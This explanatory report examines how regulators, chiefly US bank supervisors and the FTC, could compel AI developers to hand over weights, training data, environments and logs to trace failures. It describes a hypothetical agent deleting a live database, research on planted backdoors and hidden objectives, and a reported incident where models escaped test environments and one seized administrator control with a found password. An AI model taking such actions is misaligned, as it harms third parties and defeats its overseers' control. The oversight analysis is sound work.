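# Regulators' legal powers to obtain model weights, training data and logs from AI developers

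## The evidence needed to trace an AI failure to training, and the kinds of legal power that can reach it

Regulators have legal powers to make AI developers report on their models, answer questions about them, hand over records or open their systems to inspection. Legislatures wrote many of these powers before modern AI, to deal with banks, consumer fraud or personal data, and they now apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable models. Other powers, including parts of the European Union's AI Act, explicitly cover AI models.

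These legal powers matter most after something has gone wrong. An AI system can do harm because a user gave it a bad instruction, a connected program supplied false information, or because of how the developer trained it. These causes can look the same from outside. The customer usually has some of the evidence about the instruction, but only the developer has the evidence about the training.

### How developers make a model, and the records each stage leaves

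A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the developer's computers adjust the weights over trillions of words of text and code until the model predicts the next piece of text well. This stage leaves behind the dataset, the code that filtered it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points in training. It also leaves logs that record the run's settings, error measurements, crashes and restarts.

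Fine-tuning continues the training process on a much smaller set of examples of the behavior the developer wants. People often write or rate these examples. The examples, the ratings, the instructions to the raters and further checkpoints remain as records.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The tasks, the software they run in and the scoring rules form a reinforcement-learning environment. This stage matters a great deal for agents, AI systems that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. The evidence it leaves includes the environments and transcripts of the attempts, with their scores.

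To deploy a model, the developer runs the final weights as a service, adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and connects the model to tools through code called scaffolding. Deployment logs record what the system received, produced and did. The training artifacts are the weights, checkpoints, training data, environments and training logs.

### A deleted database

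In a hypothetical case, a retailer gives an AI agent access to its servers and asks it to clear out old test records. The agent deletes the live customer database and the backup stored with it. When the retailer complains, the developer points to the instruction, which read "remove whatever we no longer use", and to the administrator password the retailer supplied. The retailer suspects that the agent's training caused the failure. The agent may have practiced on thousands of clean-up tasks in disposable servers, where it scored higher for freeing more disk space and lost no points for deleting a live database.

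A developer that blames the user for a failure may be right. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, points out that an agent can faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted, authenticated user. Training and use may also both contribute. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the end of a chain in which flaws in training and design combine with a particular task, set of tools and information. Attributing an incident to training means showing that those flaws caused the incident.

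An investigator would start with the deployment logs, which record the exact instruction, the system prompt, what the server returned, the model's written reasoning and the commands it ran. If the server had labeled the live database "test", the inquiry into training might end there. According to Ezell and colleagues, a user's prompt can help explain only the circumstances of the incident, while the model's reasoning and actions can help identify every type of cause. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect the computation behind its answer, however. Without the logs, the investigator would have only the parties' conflicting accounts of the instruction. Logs are also short-lived. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing.

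The investigator can run the final weights in a replica of the retailer's servers and repeat the incident many times with differently worded instructions. If the agent still deletes live data in some runs when told to touch only test records, the wording cannot be the whole explanation. This test works only if it uses the same model that did the damage. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, observe that a provider may update or retire a model without notice between the incident and the investigation, and that an outsider usually cannot check.

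How much access an investigator needs to a model's internals depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and their access to the audited model. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive in catching a developer that passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. In detecting lies by four language models, access to a first internal layer was crucial, but access to further layers was not. All three audits were simulated, and two of them tested small purpose-built classifiers. Applied to the database case, the results suggest that queries would be enough to count how often the agent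 deletes things, but that verifying test results supplied by the developer would require more than queries.

Even complete access to the final weights does not show where the tendency came from. Checkpoints help narrow that down because the investigator can run the same test on each saved copy and see when the deletions begin. If the tendency is absent after fine-tuning but present halfway through reinforcement learning, that points to the reinforcement learning environments. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this kind of timing in open models, where broad misbehavior typically developed late in fine-tuning, after the model had done 75 to 100 percent of its learning of the narrow task. The experimenters had no intermediate checkpoints for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so they tried to imitate them by fine-tuning on the dataset in slices. They gave up because small slices produced no measurable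 change and large ones skipped the transition.

The training data can hold a cause that nobody would guess from the behavior. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning on narrow material, such as risky financial advice, produced broad misbehavior, known as emergent misalignment. Another test model was trained on examples in which the user was always correct and the model always agreed, which was meant to make it confirm wrong answers too. The retailer's equivalent would be administration examples in which every deletion happened to be safe. No single example would look wrong, and an investigator without the dataset could not rule this explanation out. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

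Testing the retailer's own theory requires the reinforcement-learning environments. Their scoring code would show at once whether the model gained points for freeing disk space and whether it lost any for losing data. Without the environments, the theory that training rewarded deletion remains a guess, however often the model deletes things in tests.

Training logs connect the other evidence by showing which version of which environment the developer used and for how long. They also show whether its staff saw warning signs, which may matter as much for liability as for causation. Records of what changed between versions help for the same reason. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, even OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly.

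An investigator with a full set of artifacts would still have to work out which part of training caused a failure. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behavior in a small language model by rewarding it for producing a nonsense word in reply to a trigger. Retraining without the rewarded attempts cut the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing an equal number of random attempts changed nothing. This is direct evidence of a training cause, but Nautiyal knew in advance which attempts to remove. Standard methods for finding them did poorly. Ranking training steps by how strongly they pushed on the weights, with no information about the behavior, matched or beat the best of those methods in two of the three runs. The training logs also held only hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text, so part of the analysis had to use newly generated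 attempts. The study is one researcher's work on one model of 1.5 billion parameters, but it suggests that an investigator may need enough material and computing power to rerun part of the training.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case in which an AI financial assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the cause to poisoned fine-tuning data with high confidence, the firm using the assistant does so with medium confidence, and the regulator, which sees only outputs, with low confidence. These ratings are the two researchers' judgment, and no one has tested them on real investigations. It is harder to dispute that short-lived evidence is lost unless someone records it, and that the durable evidence, often the best guide to the cause, stays with the developer.

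### Seeing a summary, querying a model, inspecting it and taking a copy

A right of "access" can mean several things, and they differ greatly in what they would contribute to the database case.

The weakest evidence is a summary written by the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out degrees of disclosure for training data. The minimal degree covers details such as excluded topics and the fields included in fine-tuning. The fullest adds the dataset's composition, the filtering process and controlled searches of the data. A statement that the agent "practiced system administration" would satisfy the minimal degree without revealing anything about scoring. Outside reviewers have worked from summaries. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*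 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for the evaluation group METR using only the company's internal report.

Querying lets the investigator choose the tests. Charnock and colleagues count sampling checkpoints as query access, so a developer could in principle let an outsider run the database test on every saved checkpoint without exposing any weights. But no one can try every input, and query methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only in response to a hidden trigger.

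Inspectors working on the developer's premises, or through a remote interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, can examine the model's internal computations and run experiments such as further training. This access may not cover how the model was made. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore separates access to weights and internals from "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and logs. It reports that evaluators had rarely if ever received training data or model internals. Time and scope also limit inspections. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, but they could not query the main model involved, and how the behavior arose in training was out of scope.

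A right to inspect evidence does not include a right to disclose it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

Taking a copy gives the most independence. The developer can't alter or delete the copy, and a second expert can repeat the first one's tests, which matters if the finding has to hold up in court. Copying also carries the largest risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that wider access to weights, even for a company's own auditors, could lead to catastrophic misuse or threaten national security. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend on-site programs or special interfaces, with the same model version and runtime environment as in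 the incident. That seems enough to answer most of the retailer's questions, provided somebody has preserved the originals.

### The kinds of legal power

The table ranks the powers from least to most reliance on the developer's own account and selection of material. A retention order comes last because it does not by itself give the authority any material.

| Power | What the authority gets | What limits it |
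|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | The developer's account of an incident or a training run, once a set condition occurs | The developer judges whether the condition has occurred and writes the account |
| Request for information | Answers to questions the authority has chosen | The developer words the answers; some requests carry no penalty for refusal |
| Order to produce documents | Existing records, which may include training logs and datasets | The developer runs the search, and may dispute that weights or environments are "documents" |
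| Evaluation access | Results of the authority's own tests on the model | The developer supplies the version and the interface |
| On-site inspection | Direct sight of systems and records, and often answers from staff | Inspectors must know where to look, and may have no right to take copies |
| Continuing examination | Repeated inspection without an incident to justify it | It exists only where a law places the company under permanent supervision |
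| Criminal search | Originals or copies, seized without the developer's cooperation | It requires suspicion of a crime and usually a judge's warrant |
| Retention order | Nothing to read; the developer must keep specified material | It is useful only alongside a power to obtain the material |

The ranking is rough. For tracing a failure to training, an order to produce documents that covers the reinforcement-learning environments is more useful than evaluation access limited to queries, even though such access lets the tester choose the questions. In the database case, a duty to report might produce one paragraph blaming the instruction. A production order could obtain the scoring code, and an inspection could check that the developer had run that code. The retention order would have to come first, within days, because some companies keep logs only briefly and companies have few duties to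 keep training artifacts.

Several of these powers exist in both voluntary and compulsory forms. A demand is compulsory process if a court can enforce it or if refusal carries a penalty. Government testers may have deep access to a model under a voluntary agreement but no remedy if the developer ends the agreement.

How useful a legal power is after an AI failure therefore depends on who may use it and against whom, what material it covers, what the penalty for refusal is, and whether anyone has yet used it to obtain training artifacts.

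## Bank examination as a precedent for continuing access to models, 1864 to 2026

US bank supervisors have had continuing access to private companies' records since the Civil War, and they can use it without an incident or a court order. Because banks rely heavily on statistical models, examiners have also long asked how a company built a model and whether it works.

Three federal agencies do most bank examinations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that join it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks.

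### The power to examine

The OCC's power to examine banks dates from an act of 1864, according to the source notes in Justia's *1994 US Code* (1994), and is now section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code. The current text, in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, lets the Comptroller send examiners into every national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. Examiners may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. That wording avoids any dispute over whether a model is a "document", since a bank would struggle to argue that its lending model is not among its affairs. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have similar powers over the banks they supervise.

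In 1933 Congress extended examinations to banks' affiliates. If an affiliate refuses to be examined, the bank can forfeit its franchise, and the statute also sets a penalty of up to $5,000 a day. The Comptroller may publish the examination report on a bank that has not satisfactorily followed the report's recommendations within 120 days. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

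Supervisors examine the largest banks continuously. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on what AI regulators could learn from finance and nuclear power, reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. The OCC keeps staff permanently in banks' offices, while British supervisors tend not to. Supervisors mostly read the internal reports that large banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. They also meet managers regularly and can ask follow-up questions.

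### What supervisors expect of a bank's models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a letter known as SR 11-7. They defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Credit scores and loss forecasts are typical examples.

Under SR 11-7, a bank was expected to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. Its documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and what its limitations were. People who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result would normally validate it. They would assess the design and data, check that the model was working as intended, and compare its forecasts with actual outcomes. The bank was expected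 to review every model at least once a year, including models it had bought.

The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook for examiners on the subject. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is looser. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance no longer includes an annual review and now describes a model inventory as common industry practice. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

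Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage the risks of these systems under the expectations that apply to banking generally. In April the agencies also planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI. According to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, they had not yet issued it in June. The article also says that examiners were already questioning banks about the technology by then, but were not yet prescribing how to use it.

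### One credit model under examination

Suppose a state-chartered bank uses a model to score car loan applications, and FDIC examiners arrive in early 2026, before the guidance changes. The examiners select the procedures that suit the bank from their checklist, the FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025).

Examiners begin with the model inventory. The entry for the car-loan model gives its purpose, inputs and risk level, the dates of its last revision and validation, and the names of the people who built and validated it. The development file shows that the developers left out applicants with irregular incomes because their records were incomplete. Following the checklist, examiners ask why the bank excluded this data and whether doing so biased the sample. They also look at how the developers divided the data between training and testing, and whether each variable moves the score in a direction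 that makes sense.

Examiners next read the validation report. They may also read the validators' résumés and check whether anyone had a reason to withhold bad news. Here the validators failed the model because of the missing applicants, but the lending department kept using it, so the examiners ask why. Monitoring reports show more defaults than forecast among self-employed borrowers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* booklet, the handbook withdrawn in 2026, also directed its examiners to review cases where staff had overridden a model, because frequent overrides often mean the model needs revision.

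Finally, the examiners check the change log and ask whether the bank's policy requires it to keep earlier versions of the model. If the bank has kept them, it can run old and new versions on the same applications to see when the problem began. The examiners can then trace the bad loans to a choice the developers made about training data. The bank had these records ready because it expected an examiner to ask for them. In the case of the deleted database, the retailer would need much the same records from its AI supplier.

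The bank examiners' method would need changes before regulators could use it on AI developers. Examiners mostly judge the bank's documentation and controls, and their checklist does not require them to retrain the model. A traditional credit scorecard is also unusually easy to read. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) contrasts such scorecards, which use a short list of factors with fixed weights, with AI models that banks rent and that keep changing. An examiner can check whether a higher income raises a credit score, but there is no comparable check for each of the billions of weights in a language model.

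### Why banks cooperate

Banks rarely make supervisors go to court for access, largely because they need so much else from those supervisors. When examiners find a problem, they can formally require the bank's management to fix it. Their findings also affect the bank's CAMELS rating, which grades capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and can hold up a merger. Section 1818 of Title 12 lets the agencies go further and order a bank to stop a practice, impose fines, remove executives or end its deposit insurance, and a bank that loses its charter can no longer operate as a bank.

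Confidentiality makes it less risky for banks to cooperate with their supervisors. Ratings and examination reports are confidential, and a bank can give its supervisor legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. Section 484 also protects national banks from other inspectors unless federal law, a court or Congress authorizes them. But confidentiality can keep people harmed by a bank from learning what its supervisor found. If a bank-style supervisor traced the deletion of the retailer's database to a training environment, the retailer might never find out.

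### Reaching an AI developer as a bank's supplier

A bank supervisor today could probably examine a service that an AI developer provides to a bank, but would have a much weaker claim to the developer's training artifacts.

Bank supervisors' power to examine outside service providers comes from the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank has an outside company perform a covered service, the supervisor may examine the company's performance of that service as if the bank were doing the work on its own premises, according to GovInfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. The bank must notify its supervisor within 30 days. Supervisors already use this power to examine significant service providers and write reports on them, according to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025).

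Cunningham (2024), in *The Limits of the Bank Service Company Act*, notes that the Act applies only to the services it lists, which include bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work. AI developers now sell banks tools that come close to this description, such as the Anthropic agents for underwriting support and compliance work described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Races OpenAI to Capture the Banking’s Services Core*. An agent that scores loan applications seems to fit the list, but it is harder to say whether a general chatbot that helps staff draft emails does.

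The scope of an examination would depend on what "performance" means. The term clearly covers the logs of an agent's work on a bank's loan files. The text can be read to include or exclude the reinforcement-learning environments in which the developer trained the underlying model, perhaps months before the bank signed a contract. A supervisor could argue that it would have seen those environments if the bank had trained the model itself, and that the Act gives it the same access to a supplier.

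Enforcement is also doubtful. The Act expressly applies the penalties of section 1818 to "bank service companies", which are companies owned by banks, according to the definitions in OpenJurist's *Title 12*. OpenAI and Anthropic are not bank service companies. The agencies may issue orders needed to carry out the Act, but that provision carries no penalty. If a developer refused, the agencies' easiest course would be to press the bank to change suppliers.

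Banks have little leverage of their own. In a report on a roundtable of banks, suppliers and former regulators, the Consumer Bankers Association (2026) and its co-authors warned that banks may be unable to get development information and test results from large vendors. Participants saw the Act as a poor near-term remedy because there are too few examiners and it is unclear which vendors it covers. The Association and its co-authors thought many of these obstacles were a matter of priorities. They did not think the legal question of whether an agency can issue a formal finding directly to a company that is not a bank was obviously insurmountable, but they recommended studying the power before relying on it. More immediately, they suggested that banks report vendors that refuse to provide information.

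The roundtable treated the examination of AI developers as a future possibility. Examination reports are confidential, so outsiders could not easily tell if an examination had already taken place. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported that as of February 2025 the regulator of credit unions had no authority to examine technology suppliers, including AI developers. When Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of cyberattacks in April 2026, the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair summoned Wall Street leaders to make sure that banks were protecting themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

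### Proposals to supervise AI developers like banks

The Wharton professors Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in May for giving a supervisor direct authority over AI developers. They called bank supervision "the best framework" for overseeing the most advanced AI companies, according to passages quoted in A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile blog post. They said that banks tell supervisors things the banks could never safely make public. Industry fees could pay for an AI supervisor whose leaders the president could remove and whose expert staff would be insulated from daily politics.

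In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills defines supervision as broad access to information combined with discretion to act on it. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff, observe meetings, and delay a model's release if they found a serious risk. In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision is justified only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, and that frontier AI meets that test.

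The proposals are less clear about training artifacts. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* lists written reasoning, output logs, model internals and, in some circumstances, training data as material supervisors might access. It considers training algorithms unlikely to interest supervisors and does not mention reinforcement-learning environments. In the database case, supervisors could therefore miss the crucial scoring code. The essay proposes that supervisors examine the weights at the developer's offices, without taking a copy, to keep them secure.

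AI developers hold no charter, so a supervisor would lack much of the leverage that makes bank examination work. Menand (2023) describes bank supervision as part of an arrangement in which the state delegates the creation of money to specially chartered banks and supervisors oversee the managers who run them. Training a model involves no such delegated power. Wills would create the missing leverage by law, barring companies from training a model above a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Congress would first have to decide that training a large model requires permission. New York has already given its bank supervisor, the Department of Financial Services, a role in overseeing AI developers, and one draft bill in Congress would place government evaluators inside those companies.

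Qualified examiners would be hard to find, since AI companies pay far more than governments do. A regulator could partly address this by following the example of the Comptroller of the Currency, who can set salaries outside the normal federal pay scales and covers the agency's costs with fees from banks. But examiners would still have no agreed way to measure how safe a model is.

Long contact with a company can also make supervisors too sympathetic to it, especially if they hope to work there later. Wills suggests rotating them at least every five years and making them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised. Another risk is that supervisors' duties keep growing. In slides on the history of bank supervision, Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2026) observe that once supervision existed to manage leftover risks, Congress "kept adding residual risks". *Experts Everywhere*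 objects that government employees leak information and that Chinese spies would target whatever a supervisor held. The post offers little evidence, but Wills also lists security among the main dangers. Others prefer a different approach from finance, described in Lawfare, in which an industry body writes and enforces rules for its own members under a government agency's supervision.

The most damaging evidence against bank supervision is its own record. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) recounts how regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank in spring 2023, three of the four largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets. All three had been under supervision for years. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had seen much of the trouble. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for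 its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had access but did not make the bank fix the problems in time. This is a serious objection to relying on supervisors to prevent an AI disaster. It matters less for working out the cause afterward, when an investigator mainly needs the records to exist and the right to see them.

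## The US Federal Trade Commission's demands for information and orders to delete models, 2019 to 2026

AI developers answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US federal agency for consumer protection and competition. Under section 6 of the FTC Act, as published on govinfo, the agency can investigate almost any company except banks, some savings institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers. Unlike bank supervisors, the FTC keeps no examiners inside companies, and it usually starts investigating after something has gone wrong.

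Section 5 of the Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) calls a practice deceptive if it involves a material claim, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. An AI system's failure does not by itself meet either test. In the case of the deleted database, the FTC would need some reason to suspect, for example, that the developer had advertised its agent as safe on live servers after the agent had deleted live data in the developer's own tests.

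### Civil investigative demands

The FTC's main tool in consumer protection cases is the civil investigative demand (CID), which works much like a subpoena. It can require documents, physical objects, written answers and sworn testimony.

The FTC's commissioners first pass a resolution authorizing compulsory process on a subject. One commissioner must then sign each demand, and section 20 of the FTC Act (reproduced by Counsel Stack) forbids them to delegate the signature to staff. In November 2023 the FTC passed a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI, so staff can now ask a commissioner to sign a demand to an AI developer without a new vote.

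The demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate, and must describe each class of material clearly enough for the recipient to identify it. The recipient would probably challenge a demand for "everything about training". A demand for the scoring code of every environment in which the model could delete files would be much harder to challenge, but investigators would first have to know that such environments existed.

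The FTC can send a demand to anyone who may hold relevant material, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. For example, it could send one to the cloud company that stores a developer's checkpoints or the contractor that built its reinforcement-learning environments.

A recipient that objects negotiates with FTC staff, who often narrow the request. It can also petition the commissioners to change or cancel the demand. Section 20 (official text on govinfo) allows 20 days to file, or less if the response is due sooner, although staff can extend the time. A petition pauses the deadline only for the contested parts of the demand. FTC rules normally make petitions public, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has a reason not to file one.

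When the company hands over documents, someone who knows the facts must swear that the production is complete. If the company refuses, the FTC must ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. The statute sets no fine for refusing a demand, and the company can be punished for contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. Judges generally enforce demands that are relevant to a lawful investigation and not unreasonably burdensome, though a developer could raise constitutional objections.

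A CID also helps to preserve evidence. In its standard instructions, the FTC tells recipients to suspend routine deletion of anything relevant, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. However, developers that keep deployment logs only briefly may have deleted them before the CID arrives.

### Section 6(b) orders

Section 6(b) of the Act lets the FTC order companies to file reports or answer written questions about their business, conduct, practices and management. The agency can use these orders for wide-ranging studies with no law-enforcement purpose, so it does not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. It may publish what it learns when that serves the public interest, but it may not publish trade secrets.

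A company can petition to limit or cancel a 6(b) order, much as it can with a CID. If it fails to answer, the FTC sends a notice of default, and after 30 days the company owes a penalty for each further day (about $700 in 2025). That amount is trivial for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, so the prospect of a court order again puts more pressure on it to comply.

Section 20 requires the FTC to follow the CID procedure when it uses its section 6 powers, including 6(b), to investigate suspected unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC could use a 6(b) study to ask every large developer how it trains agents to handle deletions, but it would need a CID to investigate one developer for misleading safety claims.

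### Weights, datasets and logs

Neither power mentions model weights, datasets or logs. For CIDs, Congress defined "documentary material" with a list of paper-era items, such as books, records, memoranda, tabulations and charts, ending with "other document". The word "includes" introduces the list, so it is not exhaustive. The FTC's procedural rules also cover electronically stored information, defined broadly enough to take in data compilations in any electronic medium.

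Logs and training datasets fit this language easily. Reinforcement-learning environments are mostly software, and companies regularly produce source code in litigation. Weights are harder to classify. The FTC could call them a data compilation, or demand a drive containing them as a "tangible thing", which section 20 lists separately. A developer could reply that weights are a product, not a record, and that copying them would create a security risk out of proportion to their value as evidence. No court appears to have decided the question.

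Even if the FTC won that argument, it would receive a set of files and would need its own computers and experts to run them. Section 20 gives it no right to work on the developer's premises, and it is unclear whether a demand for "written reports" could oblige a developer to run new tests. The wording of 6(b) is an even weaker basis for demanding a model, because a copy of a model is hard to describe as a report, although FTC orders under 6(b) often request existing documents as well as answers.

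### Demands to AI developers, 2023 to 2026

The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI is the best documented, because the *Washington Post* published it that July. In the 20-page document, the agency asked whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices involving privacy, data security or risks of harm to consumers, including harm to their reputations. It asked OpenAI to describe in detail the data used to train each language model, including where OpenAI had obtained it, which parts came from websites or other companies, and how staff had vetted it. The agency also asked about the use of human feedback in training, complaints that ChatGPT made false statements about real people, and a March 2023 bug that had shown some users the titles of other people's chats and some subscribers' payment details.

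These questions covered both incidents and training, and an investigator would need both in the database case. But the FTC asked mainly for descriptions, so it had to rely on OpenAI's own account of its data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticized the leak and promised to cooperate. The answers did not become public, and the investigation does not appear to have led to a complaint.

In January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about large cloud companies' investments in AI developers. A staff report a year later described the cloud companies' rights to a share of revenue, to consultation and to sensitive technical information. The study was about competition, so it reveals little about access to training evidence after a failure. It shows that the FTC can use 6(b) to obtain confidential contracts from the leading developers within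 a year.

The orders of September 2025 dealt more directly with harm. The FTC sent them to seven companies offering companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies develop characters, process users' messages, and test for harm to children before and after release. It published its questions but not the companies' answers. Reports from such studies can take years. The FTC began a study of social media companies in December 2020 and reported on it in September 2024.

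The largest known investigation began in summer 2026. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on September 30 that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into leading AI developers and METR, a nonprofit evaluation group. The FTC Act's definition of a corporation covers only companies organized for their own profit or that of their members. That could protect METR from a charge under section 5, but the FTC can send a CID to any legal entity, including a nonprofit.

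On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

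On October 26, the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Testimony could help trace a failure, because staff can explain under oath which training changes they considered and what warning signs they saw.

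Anthropic disclosed its CID in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The prospectus also describes an incident whose cause is open to argument. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that four models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. An error during testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organization's system.

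The configuration error explains how the model could reach that system, but not why it kept going until it had broken in. To find out why, an investigator would want to know what training had rewarded. Anthropic has since paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments. None of the press reports mentions a request for environments, weights or checkpoints. The 50-page demands may well contain one, and "safeguarding practices" is a broad heading, but the known uses of the CID against AI developers do not show that the FTC has ever obtained a model or the means to retrain one.

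### What companies have had to delete

The FTC has gone further in ordering companies to destroy models. These model deletion orders, also called algorithmic disgorgement, began with the case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. The table lists the main cases through 2024.

| Company and year | Violation the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
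|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collected Facebook data through a personality quiz that falsely promised not to take identifying details | The data, and any work product that came even partly from it, including algorithms and equations |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, facial measurements taken without consent, and face-recognition models built with users' photos or videos |
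| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The unlawfully collected data, and models or algorithms built with it |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Collected schoolchildren's data without valid consent | Models and algorithms built with data for which it lacked consent from parents or schools |
| Ring, 2023 | Let staff and contractors view private home videos and trained algorithms on customers' videos without consent | Certain older videos and facial measurements, and data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
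| Amazon (Alexa), 2023 | Kept children's voice recordings too long and failed to honor deletion requests | Inactive child accounts and certain recordings and location data, but no existing models |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | Images used in or collected by the system, and data, models and algorithms derived from them |
| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing data after promising that its software would protect users from tracking | Browsing data passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and products and algorithms Jumpshot had derived from it |

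In the Alexa case, Amazon only had to stop training or improving its products with data that customers had asked it to delete. It did not have to destroy the speech models it already had, although lists of model deletion orders often include the case.

The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid was chiefly about how the pharmacy chain's face recognition system had performed. The FTC said Rite Aid had used poor-quality images, had not tested the technology's accuracy, and had let staff follow or confront innocent customers. Rite Aid also had to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years. In most of the other cases, the violation was in how the company had obtained or kept the data, and the FTC wanted to stop it from profiting from the results. Rite Aid is therefore the closest precedent for an AI failure, though its system was very different from a modern language model.

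None of these cases involved a general-purpose language model. If the FTC applied an order covering any model built "in part" from unlawful data to one, a small batch of improperly collected children's messages might force a developer to delete a model trained on trillions of words, which would severely harm the developer and its customers. Supporters of such orders value that deterrent, because a company that only has to delete the data keeps most of what it gained. A developer would probably propose retraining without the data or altering the model to remove the data's influence, but it can be hard to prove that such an alteration has worked.

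### The legal basis and *AMG Capital*

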